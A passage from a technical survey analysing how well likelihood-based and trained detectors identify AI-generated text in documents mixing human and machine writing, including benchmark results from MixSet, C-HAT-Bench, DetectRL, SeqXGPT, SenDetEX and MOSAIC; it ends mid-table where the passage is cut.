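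This reconstruction also makes the comparison with pure text doubtful. A detector that wrongly flags 84% of human texts can't get an F1 above 0.70 on a balanced test, but log-likelihood got 0.834 on pure text after the same retraining. The two tests must have differed in their human texts, their thresholds or their balance of human and machine texts, so the fall from 0.834 to 0.624 doesn't measure the effect of mixing alone.

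Radar's usual score of 0.877 would mean that it flagged all 50 mixed texts but also 14 human ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 on every set, so it ranked the texts almost perfectly and mainly needed a stricter threshold. Mixed text therefore contains evidence that average probabilities and ranks don't capture. Radar was trained on the same kinds of revision it was tested on, but it also did well when Zhang and colleagues trained it on one kind and tested it on others.

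### Why one threshold cannot serve

Retraining a logistic regression on a single score can move the threshold but can't change the order in which it ranks the texts, so its AUROC on pure text was 0.931 both before and after retraining.

Labelling all mixed text as machine-generated makes that threshold hard to set. Polished human texts are only slightly more predictable than unpolished ones, so a threshold loose enough to catch them also catches many human texts. Texts humanised by GPT-4 are *less* predictable than human writing, so any threshold that catches most of them will also flag nearly all human texts.

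The AUROCs on mixed text confirm this. For log-likelihood, they were 0.51 to 0.71 on polished texts, 0.78 on texts that people had adapted, and 0.21 on texts humanised by GPT-4. The published AUROCs for completion and rewriting are less useful because they don't match the flagging rates and F1 scores. The column headings may have been swapped.

Luo and colleagues also avoided the need for a threshold by comparing each MixSet text with its own original, which cancels out differences in topic and writer. They counted how often the score moved in the right direction, which is towards "machine" for a polished human text. Log-likelihood moved the right way for 65% of the texts whose words GPT-4 had polished and only 41% of those it had rewritten. For Llama 2's revisions, the figure ranged from 74% to 95%. GPT-4's revisions therefore often made a text look more human, and no choice of threshold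 could correct that.

Their results for LRR are harder to trust. LRR moved in the expected direction for only 8% of the texts GPT-4 had humanised, compared with 97% for log-likelihood. Typos and slang should lower LRR too, so its sign was probably reversed.

### Later tests on polished text

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested how little polishing triggers a detector by having five models polish MixSet's 300 human texts to different degrees. GLTR flagged 26.9% of the texts after they asked GPT-4o to edit 1% of the words, and 40.9% after they asked it for "extremely minor" polishing.

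GLTR reportedly flagged 6.83% of the unpolished texts, but this is probably too low. It would mean 20.5 texts out of 300, which is impossible, but it matches 41 out of 600, the combined number of human and machine texts used to set the threshold. If GLTR flagged 41 of the 300 human texts, the true rate was 13.7%, and extremely minor polishing would still have tripled it.

Part of the increase may come from corrected punctuation and capitalisation. In one blog post, GPT-4o mostly added commas and capitalised names such as "wednesday" and "bethany", which would make the tokens easier to predict. GPT-4o also edited more than Llama 3.1 70B when asked for extremely minor polishing. On a scale from 0, where two texts use the same words, to 1, where they share none, GPT-4o's versions differed from the originals by 0.20 on average and Llama's by 0.09.

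More polishing did not reliably lead to more flags. GLTR flagged fewer texts with major polishing than texts with extremely minor polishing. Saha and Feizi suggest that newer models write more like humans when they have more freedom, which fits the low flag rates for GPT-4's rewrites in MixSet.

Likelihood scores also did poorly in tests from 2026. Quaremba and colleagues found that log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.43 on human paragraphs that a model had extended and 0.51 on texts whose style a model had changed. LRR scored 0.41 and 0.51. Their linear probes, trained on the same tasks, scored at least 0.89 on both.

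Tang and colleagues showed how much depends on the labels. Their comparison of draft source and final wording, on a mix of edited and unedited texts, also covered log-likelihood and LRR. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Labelled by who wrote the draft | Labelled by the final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| LRR | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Under the final-wording labels, AI-edited human drafts are machine text and humanised machine drafts are human text. Log-likelihood matches these labels fairly well but is almost useless for identifying who wrote the draft. Given one text of each kind, it rated the AI-edited human draft as more machine-like about 75% of the time. A student who wrote an essay and had AI polish it would therefore usually look more suspicious than one who had AI write the essay and then disguised it.

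### What to call polished text

Zhang and colleagues labelled mixed text as machine-generated in their two-class tests because otherwise a student could evade detection by changing a few words of a generated essay. But the same label also applies to a draft written by a non-native speaker and corrected for grammar by a model, a use they describe as common.

Saha and Feizi object that calling lightly polished writing AI-generated leads to false accusations of plagiarism and exaggerates how much online text machines write. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical scientific writing, reverses MixSet's label in its public demo, which groups polished text with human text and reports only generated text as AI. On a benchmark of reviews, it classified at least 90% of model-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of human reviews polished by a model. This suits a journal that allows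 polishing but doesn't help a teacher who forbids it, because a "human" result doesn't rule out AI editing.

Labelling AI-polished text as machine-generated has a further drawback for detectors that score predictability, because human editing can shift the scores in the same way. In the documents that Park and colleagues studied, professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate by 6.4 percentage points. A detector tuned to catch light AI polishing would probably flag more writers who had paid a human editor.

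A third class for mixed text avoids forcing polished writing into the human or machine class. A detector that gives a single score then needs two thresholds, and this works only if mixed texts reliably score between human and machine texts, which the GPT-4 humanised texts in MixSet clearly don't. Bao and colleagues chose two thresholds for each zero-shot detector on validation data and sorted texts into human, AI-edited and fully generated. Binoculars had an average F1 of 0.42 across the three classes and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.41, compared with 0.92 for the team's own trained detector, MixDetect. Random guessing would get about 0.33 if the classes were equal in size.

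The third class, mixed text, can also be too broad. It includes both a grammar-checked email and a lightly edited machine answer, which a teacher would probably treat very differently. When Zhang and colleagues trained Radar on three classes, its F1 was between 0.80 and 0.89 on every set except the two that people had adapted, where it fell to 0.43 and 0.51. Those two sets contained machine-generated answers with fairly light human changes.

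Saha and Feizi recommend labels with several tiers, or probabilities, to show how much AI contributed. Such labels require a score that rises with the amount of AI editing, but GLTR's flagging rates on Saha and Feizi's data did not. Trained detectors come closer. On the same data, MixDetect's estimate of the overall magnitude of editing rose from 0.085 for extremely minor polishing to 0.317 for major polishing. One of Quaremba and colleagues' linear probes, trained only to separate human from machine text, also produced scores that correlated strongly with the amount of editing.

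MixDetect also distinguished AI editing from human revision. For 86 human drafts, Bao and colleagues report an average magnitude of 0.011 both before and after the writers revised them, but 0.594 after AI editing. MixDetect was less reliable when experts edited AI-written responses. The estimate should fall after such edits, but it did so in only about two-thirds of cases.

With an accurate score for the extent of AI editing, a school or publisher would still have to decide how much to allow, but that decision would be separate from the measurement. MixSet's two-class label combines the two by treating any text revised by AI as machine-generated.

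## C-HAT-Bench: varying the share and position of generated text

*C-HAT-Bench*, a Chinese benchmark from September 2026, varies both the share of generated text and its position. MixSet's completed texts can't show how a score changes as the generated share grows, because they all keep the first third of a human original. On C-HAT-Bench's mixed documents, the simple scores weakened less than the dilution formula predicts, but they were only moderately accurate to begin with.

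### How the benchmark mixes the two authors

The 5,000 human texts average about 1,250 characters and come in equal numbers from news, criminal case documents, Wikipedia, modern literature and answers on the website Zhihu. Six models turned them into 240,539 variants: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.6).

For the baseline, a model continued the first 30 tokens of a human text to roughly the original length. The human opening stays in the document, so even the baseline has slightly mixed authorship.

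C-HAT-Bench makes its filled texts by removing part of a human text and having a model replace it. Low coverage means 15–35% of the characters, and high coverage means 50–75%. A block is always the end of the text, and the model sees only what comes before it. Scattered text fills two or three gaps at low coverage and three or four at high coverage. The model fills these gaps one at a time and sees the text on both sides.

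The detectors scored each document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and averaged the results. Besides the familiar scores, the benchmark includes the detector from *SpecDetect* (2025), which is explained below. The AUROCs for telling each kind of text from human text were:

| Score | Baseline | Low, block | Low, scattered | High, block | High, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.743 | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.715 | 0.695 |
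| Log-rank | 0.746 | 0.644 | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| LRR | 0.712 | 0.578 | 0.560 | 0.635 | 0.610 |
| Entropy | 0.317 | 0.374 | 0.386 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| Binoculars | 0.874 | 0.634 | 0.579 | 0.770 | 0.673 |
| SpecDetect | 0.895 | 0.777 | 0.748 | 0.851 | 0.829 |

Binoculars was far better than log-likelihood on the baseline but worse on both kinds of low-coverage text. With scattered text at low coverage, log-likelihood kept 54% of its baseline margin over chance (0.131 of 0.243), while Binoculars kept only 21%. LRR, another simple score, kept 28%.

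Entropy has a low AUROC in this benchmark because high entropy is treated as the sign of machine-generated text. If low entropy is treated as the sign instead, the AUROC is 0.683 in the baseline condition and 0.614 in the low scattered condition, where it is better than Binoculars. However, the correct direction has differed between earlier tests.

### Block or scattered

Every score except entropy did worse on scattered generated text than on a block of the same nominal coverage. This may be partly because the scattered texts contain less generated writing. At low coverage they average 1,188 characters, compared with 1,274 for the texts with a block, so the models apparently filled the scattered gaps with less text than was removed. If the gaps covered 25% of the originals on average, the finished texts would be about 21% generated when scattered and 26% with a block.

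By the dilution formula, that difference is enough to account for log-likelihood's drop from 0.651 to 0.631, but it explains only about half of the drop for Binoculars. At high coverage, the estimated shares are 61% for a block and 58% for scattered text, and this difference explains very little of Binoculars' fall from 0.770 to 0.673.

It is unclear why scattering hurts Binoculars so much. Text generated to fill a gap has to lead into the sentence that follows, but a left-to-right scoring model calculates each word's probability only from the words before it. It may therefore give some words a lower probability than the generating model did. But this should affect log-likelihood too, so it is at best a partial explanation.

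### Why log-likelihood falls less than expected

If wholly generated text gives an AUROC of 0.743, the dilution formula predicts about 0.56 for text that is 25% generated. Log-likelihood got 0.651 with a block and 0.631 with scattered text. Working backwards, the formula would need these generated shares to produce the observed AUROCs:

| Score | Low, block | Low, scattered | High, block | High, scattered |
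|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 59% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| Log-rank | 56% | 48% | 83% | 74% |
| LRR | 35% | 27% | 62% | 50% |
| Binoculars | 30% | 17% | 64% | 39% |
| SpecDetect | 61% | 53% | 83% | 76% |
| *Range set by the benchmark* | *15–35%* | *15–35%* | *50–75%* | *50–75%* |

Binoculars and LRR both follow the formula closely for blocks. The other three scores behave as if the documents contained much more generated text than they do.

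The benchmark doesn't explain this, but the most likely reason is that filled passages are easier to predict than the baseline continuations. In the baseline, a model has to invent nearly a whole article from 30 tokens, whereas a model filling a gap can draw on the facts around it. In one published example, a football report about a suspended coach, the human original describes an assistant taking the coach's notes down in a lift to a named deputy team leader. In one filled version, staff carry his notes to the bench, which largely repeats what the article had already explained.

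Such repetition raises log-likelihood and lowers entropy. Binoculars measures a text's predictability relative to the level its two models predict, so it would cancel some of the effect. That fits the table and the entropy results, which fell only slightly from the baseline to high coverage.

The formula also assumes that the scores of human and generated texts vary equally. If the baseline texts' scores varied more, their AUROC would be lower than the average gap alone implies, and the formula's prediction would be too low. For example, if their scores had twice the spread of human scores, the formula would predict an AUROC of about 0.6 at a 25% share.

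A third possible reason is that the published figures average over genres of very different difficulty. If the baseline AUROC were 0.99 for legal text and 0.68 for each of the other four genres, the average would be 0.742. Diluting each genre separately would then give an average of 0.58 at a 25% share, so averaging over genres explains little on its own.

The windows probably don't help either. In a 900-token document, three windows would cover tokens 1–512, 257–768 and 389–900. The middle of the document falls in more windows than the ends, so a generated block in the last 25% would make up only 21% of the averaged score.

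### SpecDetect and the weight of unlikely tokens

SpecDetect was the best of the ten zero-shot detectors on every kind of text in the benchmark. It treats a text's token log-probabilities as a signal, applies a Fourier transform to split the signal into frequencies, and adds up the energy at all of them. The paper presents this as a frequency-based method, but the total energy doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. By a standard identity, Parseval's theorem,

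$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} |X_k|^2 = t\sum_{i=1}^{t} (\log p_i)^2$$

where $X_k$ is the transform at frequency $k$ and $t$ is the number of tokens. For windows of equal length, the score therefore ranks texts by their average *squared* log-probability. If the software first subtracts the mean from the signal, the score becomes the variance of the log-probabilities instead, which doesn't depend on order either.

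Squaring gives unlikely tokens much more weight. In the earlier example, the squared log-probabilities add up to 32.7 for passage A and 14.1 for passage B, and the token with a probability of 0.01 contributes 21.2 of passage A's total. Passage A therefore scores 2.3 times as high as B, compared with 1.4 times under log-perplexity. In GLTR's earlier tests, unlikely words separated human from generated text best, which may be why this change to log-likelihood raises the baseline AUROC from 0.743 to 0.895.

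SpecDetect also compares well with trained detectors. A classifier built on the language model BLOOMZ-3B had a higher AUROC than SpecDetect on the baseline (0.979) and on low-coverage blocks (0.808), but a lower one on the other filled texts and on rewritten texts.

### Rewritten texts and detailed prompts

In another part of the benchmark, the models rewrote whole human texts. Light rewriting polishes the wording, while deep rewriting also reorganises sentences and paragraphs.

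| Score | Light rewriting | Deep rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Log-rank | 0.623 | 0.616 |
| LRR | 0.529 | 0.516 |
| Binoculars | 0.626 | 0.648 |
| SpecDetect | 0.763 | 0.773 |

Deeper rewriting barely changed any of these scores, which matches MixSet's finding that the amount of generated wording doesn't determine how machine-like a text looks. With log-likelihood, a deeply rewritten text was about as hard to detect as one with a few scattered generated passages.

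Text written entirely by a model can also become harder to detect when it closely follows human material. GPT-5.5 extracted facts from each human text, and the six models wrote new texts from them. The AUROC of log-likelihood fell from 0.758 when the models received only a topic to 0.694 when they received a detailed outline. LRR fell further, from 0.723 to 0.606. A writer who gives a model full notes could therefore affect the score roughly as much as one who writes 25–50% of the text by hand.

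### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The appendix gives accuracy with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. If the tests had equal numbers of human and mixed texts, which fits the F1 scores published alongside, the detection rate is twice the accuracy minus 95%. For a block at low coverage, this gives:

| Score | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 56.1% | 17% |
| Log-rank | 55.3% | 16% |
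| LRR | 51.1% | 7% |
| Binoculars | 54.0% | 13% |
| SpecDetect | 63.3% | 32% |

Even SpecDetect missed about two-thirds of these documents, and LRR did little better than flagging 5% of them at random.

The same calculation at two other false positive rates shows how log-likelihood's detection rate changes with the share:

| False positive rate | Baseline | Low, block | Low, scattered | High, block | High, scattered |
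|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% | 24% | 22% | 28% | 27% |

At the looser threshold, log-likelihood flagged nearly as many texts with a small generated share as almost fully generated ones. Most of the detections may come from a few genres where even a small generated share is enough to trigger detection. Averaged over all the kinds of generated text, log-likelihood's AUROC was 0.891 on legal documents but 0.618 on news and 0.575 on literature. The F1 scores also suggest uneven detection, since the baseline F1 was 33% at the looser threshold but would have been 43% if log-likelihood had caught 30% of the texts in every genre and from every model.

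Literature may be especially hard because the human passages come from 102 modern works, some of which could have been in the scoring model's training data. Binoculars did much better on literature, with an AUROC of 0.809.

### What the design leaves open

The results cover only Chinese text, and a different window length might change them. In the "block" setting, the generated text always comes at the end of a document, so the benchmark doesn't test documents in which a model wrote the introduction or a single passage in the middle.

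A program chose which text to remove, and nobody revised what the models wrote in its place. A real writer might ask for help with the hardest paragraph, edit what the model returns, and adjust the sentences around it. C-HAT-Bench also excludes defective texts and those that came out much shorter or longer than the original. Each of the 5,000 sources went to two models, so each kind of filled text could have had 10,000 examples. The benchmark kept 9,855 texts with a generated block at low coverage but only 8,204 with scattered generated text at high coverage, and the missing texts might have scored differently.

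### Continued paragraphs on Wikipedia

There is less evidence for English text. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on tasks for which Wikipedia editors use language models. In one task, a model wrote the opening paragraph of a section. In another, it received the first part of a human paragraph and wrote the rest. In both tasks, the model also received a list of questions to answer and relevant web passages. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral-7B, wrote the texts.

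The benchmark includes LRR but has no results for plain log-likelihood or log-rank. It reports accuracy instead of AUROC, on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Language | Fully generated paragraph | Continued human paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRR | English | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| LRR | Vietnamese | 55.4% | 52.2% |
| Binoculars | English | 57.8% | 52.1% |
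| Binoculars | Vietnamese | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| mDeBERTa (trained) | English | 89.0% | 86.2% |
| mDeBERTa (trained) | Vietnamese | 86.3% | 87.4% |

LRR was at chance on fully generated English paragraphs, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of mixing. Its F1 fell from 63% to 24% between the two English tasks, though its accuracy hardly changed. This would happen if the chosen thresholds flagged most paragraphs of both kinds in the first task and few of either kind in the second.

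Binoculars started above chance but lost most of that margin in English. Quaremba and colleagues attribute the near-chance results to the mixing of human and machine text, which blurs the statistical differences these methods rely on. But mDeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on each task, lost only about three percentage points in English and gained one in Vietnamese. As with Radar's results on MixSet, this shows that the continued paragraphs contain evidence of machine generation that probability scores don't capture.

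The detailed instructions probably affect accuracy as much as the mixing does. Binoculars was over 93% accurate on whole Wikipedia articles that GPT-4o wrote from just a title. But those articles were longer than the paragraphs, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Training a detector on text from such simple prompts didn't prepare it for the editing tasks. An English mDeBERTa trained this way was at most 73.3% accurate on them, while one trained on text from two of the tasks averaged 89.7% across those tasks and three kinds of simply prompted text.

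### Random mixing in DetectRL

An older English benchmark, *DetectRL*, does report all three simple scores on mixed text. It dates from 2024, and its texts come from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. In one test, a program replaced a random quarter of the sentences in each generated text with sentences from the corresponding human text. In another, the human texts were the ones with generated sentences mixed in, and the detectors had to tell them from fully generated texts. The AUROCs were:

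| Score | No mixing | Generated texts with human sentences | Human texts with generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Log-rank | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| LRR | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Binoculars | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Log-likelihood's AUROC fell more here than the dilution formula predicts. With 75% of the text still generated, the formula predicts a drop from 0.89 to about 0.82. In the reverse test, the AUROC barely changed, although the formula also predicts 0.82 if a quarter of the sentences were swapped.

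*DetectRL* suggests that mixing affects human texts less because of their "inherent complexity". Both results could also come from swapping sentences at random. The mixed samples often lacked coherence, and a sentence that doesn't follow from the last one is hard to predict, whether a person or a model wrote it. Mixing would then make any document look more human, which would add to the effect of human sentences in a generated text and offset the effect of generated sentences in a human one. In C-HAT-Bench, by contrast, the models wrote each passage to fit its surroundings, and log-likelihood fell less than the formula predicts.

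An inconsistency makes the DetectRL figures less certain. In the benchmark's main results, log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.64 on all mixed text. This category consists of generated texts that contain human sentences (0.75) and texts that mix sentences from several models (0.90). If the human texts were the same in each comparison, the combined figure should lie between 0.75 and 0.90.

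## Judging each sentence separately

One remedy for dilution is to score each sentence separately and flag those that cross a threshold. The scores of human sentences then can't offset those of generated ones, and the flags show where the generated text is. But the detector has very little text to average over in a single sentence. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers that use the same token probabilities in more detail, and the most accurate ones also take neighbouring sentences into account.

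### A threshold for every sentence

In *SenDetEX*, Jiang, Wu and Zheng (2025) first tested three training-free detectors on short inputs. The detectors were log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and DNA-GPT, which has a model rewrite the end of a text and compares the word sequences in the two versions. The test compared 650 human stories with 350 written by DeepSeek-V3, and a second test did the same with GPT-4o. Each story had at least ten sentences, but the detectors received only the first few. The detectors generally did poorly on the shortest inputs, and their F1 rose markedly as the inputs got longer. Every story had a single author, so mixed authorship cannot explain the poor results.

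*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports a similar loss for Fast-DetectGPT, whose detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 72% to 32% when the texts were cut to 50 words, which is still two or three sentences. Binoculars' detection rate remained stable.

In *SPADE* (2026), trained detectors held up better than zero-shot ones on shortened text. The paper argues that a probability score not optimised for detection needs more text to become reliable. But setting a threshold is still a problem for trained detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the detection rate of the trained detector Radar rose from 24% to 74% on 50-word texts, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should report "not enough text" when a passage is too short for a verdict. Most single sentences would probably be too short, since log-likelihood detected little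 at 50 tokens in their tests.

Jiang and colleagues then tested sentences inside mixed documents. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o replaced about a third of the sentences in news articles and stories. Log-likelihood distinguished the generated sentences from the human ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, and Fast-DetectGPT did so with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89.

An AUROC of 0.76 is too low to be of much use for judging single sentences. If the scores of human and generated sentences are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would catch about 26% of generated sentences at a 5% false positive rate. In a 20-sentence document with six generated sentences, it would on average flag 1.6 of the six and 0.7 of the 14 human sentences. It would therefore flag about 11% of the document when 30% is generated. This underestimate is a problem for the sentence-wise baselines that researchers compare with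 PaLD.

Even these results come from conditions that favoured the detectors. Jiang and colleagues kept a mixed document only if it was more predictable to a language model than the human original. They kept an article about arrests at football matches, whose perplexity fell from 26.83 to 22.21, but rejected one about banned marches in Moscow, whose perplexity rose from 23.64 to 24.88. The generating models had up to ten attempts at each document, yet only about 3,200 of 5,000 news articles reached the final dataset for each model. Generated sentences are therefore often no more predictable than the ones they replace, and the benchmark leaves out many such cases. The scoring model had also been fine-tuned on text from the two generating models, so the detectors described as "training-free" benefited from some training.

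### SeqXGPT: keeping the whole list of probabilities

A log-likelihood detector uses only the average of a passage's log-probabilities, but a trained classifier can use the whole list in order. The classifier can then distinguish a passage with one very unlikely word from a passage in which every word is moderately unlikely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SeqXGPT*, built an early sentence detector on this idea. It works in four steps:

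1. Four open models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA) each compute a log-probability for every token.
2. The models split words into tokens differently, so the software converts their results into one value per word. Each word then has four numbers, one from each model.
3. A convolutional network looks for local patterns in the numbers, starting with windows of five words. Two Transformer layers then combine information from the whole document.
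4. A final layer labels every word, and each sentence takes the most common label among its words.

The test documents began with one to three human sentences, which a model continued. For the log-likelihood baseline, Wang and colleagues chose a threshold by eye from a histogram of sentence perplexities. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for human sentences and the F1 for generated ones:

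| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | GPT-J | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood threshold | 63.1% | 57.5% | 55.5% | 48.1% |
| DetectGPT | 54.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| RoBERTa, one sentence at a time | 84.4% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| SeqXGPT | 97.2% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 92.9% |

The threshold worked badly on LLaMA's text. According to the published recall figures, it flagged 68% of the generated sentences and 72% of the human ones.

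SeqXGPT had two advantages that a real user would lack. Its inputs included probabilities from the model that wrote the text. The human sentences also always came first, and a network that processes the whole document could learn that order.

SeqXGPT's lead almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues combined the text of all four models with text from GPT-3.5. Its macro-F1 was 95.3%, against 95.1% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score may be too high, because the five sets of documents seem to share the same 6,000 human sources, and a random split could have put the same opening sentences in both the training and test data. That would explain why RoBERTa correctly identified 92% of the human sentences in the combined test but only 62–67% in the separate tests.

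The choice of network mattered as much as the probabilities. On the harder task of naming the model that wrote each sentence, SeqXGPT had a macro-F1 of 95.7%, which fell to 56.9% without the Transformer layers. Without the convolutional layers, it labelled every sentence as human and scored 6.6%. On documents from new sources, the full version scored 92.8%, compared with 35.2% for RoBERTa on single sentences.

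### Two numbers per sentence

Kushnareva and colleagues used much simpler features in their boundary study. They reduced each sentence to the mean and standard deviation of its token log-probabilities. A small classifier then took the numbers for all ten sentences of a text and predicted which sentence was the first generated one. The texts came from RoFT, a game in which people guess where a human text becomes machine-generated, and from a new version with continuations by GPT-3.5. These are the percentages of texts for which each method found the exact boundary:

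| Method | Original RoFT | GPT-3.5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from GPT-2 | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| Probabilities from Phi-1.5 | 29.7% | 50.8% |
| Probabilities from LLaMA-2-7B | 22.3% | 41.5% |
| Sentence lengths only | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| RoBERTa (better version) | 49.6% | 54.6% |
| Always the most common answer | 15.3% | 13.8% |

Phi-1.5 beat LLaMA-2-7B although it is about a fifth of the size. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest this is because its training data included text generated by GPT-3.5. On the GPT-3.5 version, Phi-1.5 placed the boundary within one sentence of the correct position in 74.1% of the texts.

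RoBERTa was the most accurate method on topics it had been trained on. But when Kushnareva and colleagues trained on three of the four topics and tested on the fourth, the probability-based classifiers outperformed RoBERTa by a large margin. These classifiers stayed accurate on presidential speeches and short stories, but were less accurate on news. Every method did poorly on recipes, which RoBERTa tended to classify as fully generated, perhaps because of their numbered lists.

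This robustness did not extend to generators missing from the training data. In tests that left out each of the original RoFT's six generators in turn, RoBERTa did better than the Phi-based classifiers on five of them.

### Writing with a model over many turns

In all these datasets, a program decided where the generated text would go, but in CoAuthor, the 63 writers decided when to ask GPT-3 for a suggestion. In *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to label each sentence as human, generated or jointly written. They measured accuracy with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the correct labels and 1 for perfect agreement.

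The best classifier of single sentences, a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa-v3, had a kappa of only 0.40. SeqXGPT had 0.35.

Zeng and colleagues also tried dividing each essay into segments with a single author before classifying them. Every sentence in a segment then received the segment's majority label. One way to find the segments was SegFormer, a model designed to divide text by topic. For comparison, they also supplied the true segments. The results depended on the average length of an essay's true segments:

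| | Up to 3 sentences | Over 3, up to 6 | Over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of essays | 47% | 28% | 25% |
| Average number of change points | 13.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| DeBERTa, single sentences | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeBERTa, SegFormer's segments | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa, true segments | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| SeqXGPT, single sentences | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| SeqXGPT, true segments | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

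Segmentation is harmful when the author changes often. If the software misses a change point, it puts sentences by different authors into one segment and gives them all the same label, so some labels must be wrong. These mixed segments made up 36% of the detected segments in the essays with the shortest true segments, and 23% in those with the longest. A false change point does less damage because both pieces still have one author, though they are shorter and harder to classify.

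Knowing the true segments helped DeBERTa much more than SeqXGPT. SeqXGPT's mistakes on neighbouring sentences were probably related, because a majority vote over a long segment should have corrected many of them if they had been independent. They would be related if, for example, a writer's simple vocabulary made every sentence look generated. SeqXGPT was also at a disadvantage here because it was trained on single sentences, although its design relies on whole documents.

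The writers also chose from several generated suggestions, probably favouring those that sounded most like their own writing, and edited some of those they accepted. In *GL-CLiC*, Adi, Irnawan and colleagues (2025) count 23,183 human sentences in CoAuthor, 6,905 generated ones and 5,609 with wording from both. Nearly half of the sentences with any generated wording therefore also had human wording. The earlier log-likelihood results on CoAuthor showed how much harder these mixed sentences are to tell from human ones.

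Later methods have not solved the problem. GL-CLiC compares each sentence's vocabulary with that of the rest of the document and checks how well the sentence fits with those around it. It scored a macro-F1 of 61.7% across the three classes, the best result in Adi and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o, given a few labelled examples, scored 36.8%.

Labelling individual words avoids assigning a jointly written sentence to one author. In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase parts of long human documents over several rounds. They labelled words kept from the original as human and new words as generated. Detectors based on scores from a language model had an average F1 of only 0.46, and fine-tuned models did better.

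### MOSAIC and its perplexity filter

*SenFlow* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested sentence detection on text from newer models. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 16,000 biomedical and news texts. DeepSeek-V3.2 (in reasoning mode) and Kimi K2 replaced about 30% of the sentences, in one to three blocks per document.

A filter was meant to stop simple perplexity detectors from succeeding. It rejected a mixed document if its perplexity differed from the original's by more than 15 points, or if either value was too high. This should weaken likelihood detectors, but the filter could not reject a typical document for becoming more predictable. The original documents had average perplexities between 8.4 and 9.6, and perplexity can't fall below 1, so a drop of 15 points was impossible for such a document. The filter would reject it only if the generated sentences made it much harder to predict.

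The filter also checks the document as a whole, so a single sentence can still stand out. On news articles with sentences by Kimi K2, average perplexity fell from 9.51 to 8.17, so some of the likelihood signal probably remained. On the biomedical texts, DeepSeek's sentences raised it slightly, from 8.45 to 8.69, so the average there no longer indicates machine-written text.

Luo, Sun and colleagues did not test plain log-likelihood, but they scored each sentence separately with Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The AUROCs were:

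| Detector | Biomedical, DeepSeek | Biomedical, Kimi | News, DeepSeek | News, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.546 | 0.590 |
| Binoculars | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| SeqXGPT | 0.950 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.866 |
| SenDetEX | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| SenFlow | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.968 |

Fast-DetectGPT did far worse on MOSAIC than on the SenDetEX data. This may be because SenDetEX kept only documents that had become more predictable, which MOSAIC does not require, but the two datasets also used different models to generate text.

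Sentence length may be another reason. In the biomedical texts, DeepSeek's sentences averaged 13 words and Kimi's 18, compared with about 27 for the human sentences around them. Fast-DetectGPT scores shorter generated passages lower, which fits its lower AUROCs on DeepSeek's text.

The trained detectors, by contrast, did better on DeepSeek's sentences. They may have learned to treat short sentences as generated, which would be unfair to people who write that way. Luo, Sun and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation between length and detectability.

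SenFlow processes the whole document at once and represents each sentence by its token probabilities, entropies and an embedding (a list of numbers that reflects the sentence's meaning and context). It links each sentence to its neighbours and to the three most similar sentences elsewhere, and uses these links to adjust the representations. It then chooses the labels for all the sentences together, favouring the same author from one sentence to the next by a factor of about 2.5.

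The links help most with generated sentences that directly follow a human one, where SenFlow's error rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than SenDetEX's. But the preference for continuity can spread a mistake to neighbouring sentences. In one ten-sentence news report, Kimi wrote sentences 2, 3 and 10. SenFlow flagged sentences 3 to 6 and 10, so it missed one generated sentence and wrongly flagged three human ones. SenDetEX missed all three generated sentences and wrongly flagged two human ones.

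MOSAIC doesn't test the conditions that made CoAuthor difficult. Nobody chose between suggestions or edited the generated sentences, and no document had more than three generated blocks.

### What training adds to the probabilities

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of SenDetEX to see what each contributed. All versions used the same fine-tuned scoring model and were trained on news articles containing sentences written by DeepSeek-V3. The first row shows the log-likelihood baseline on the same articles.

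| Input | F1 on news | F1 on stories |
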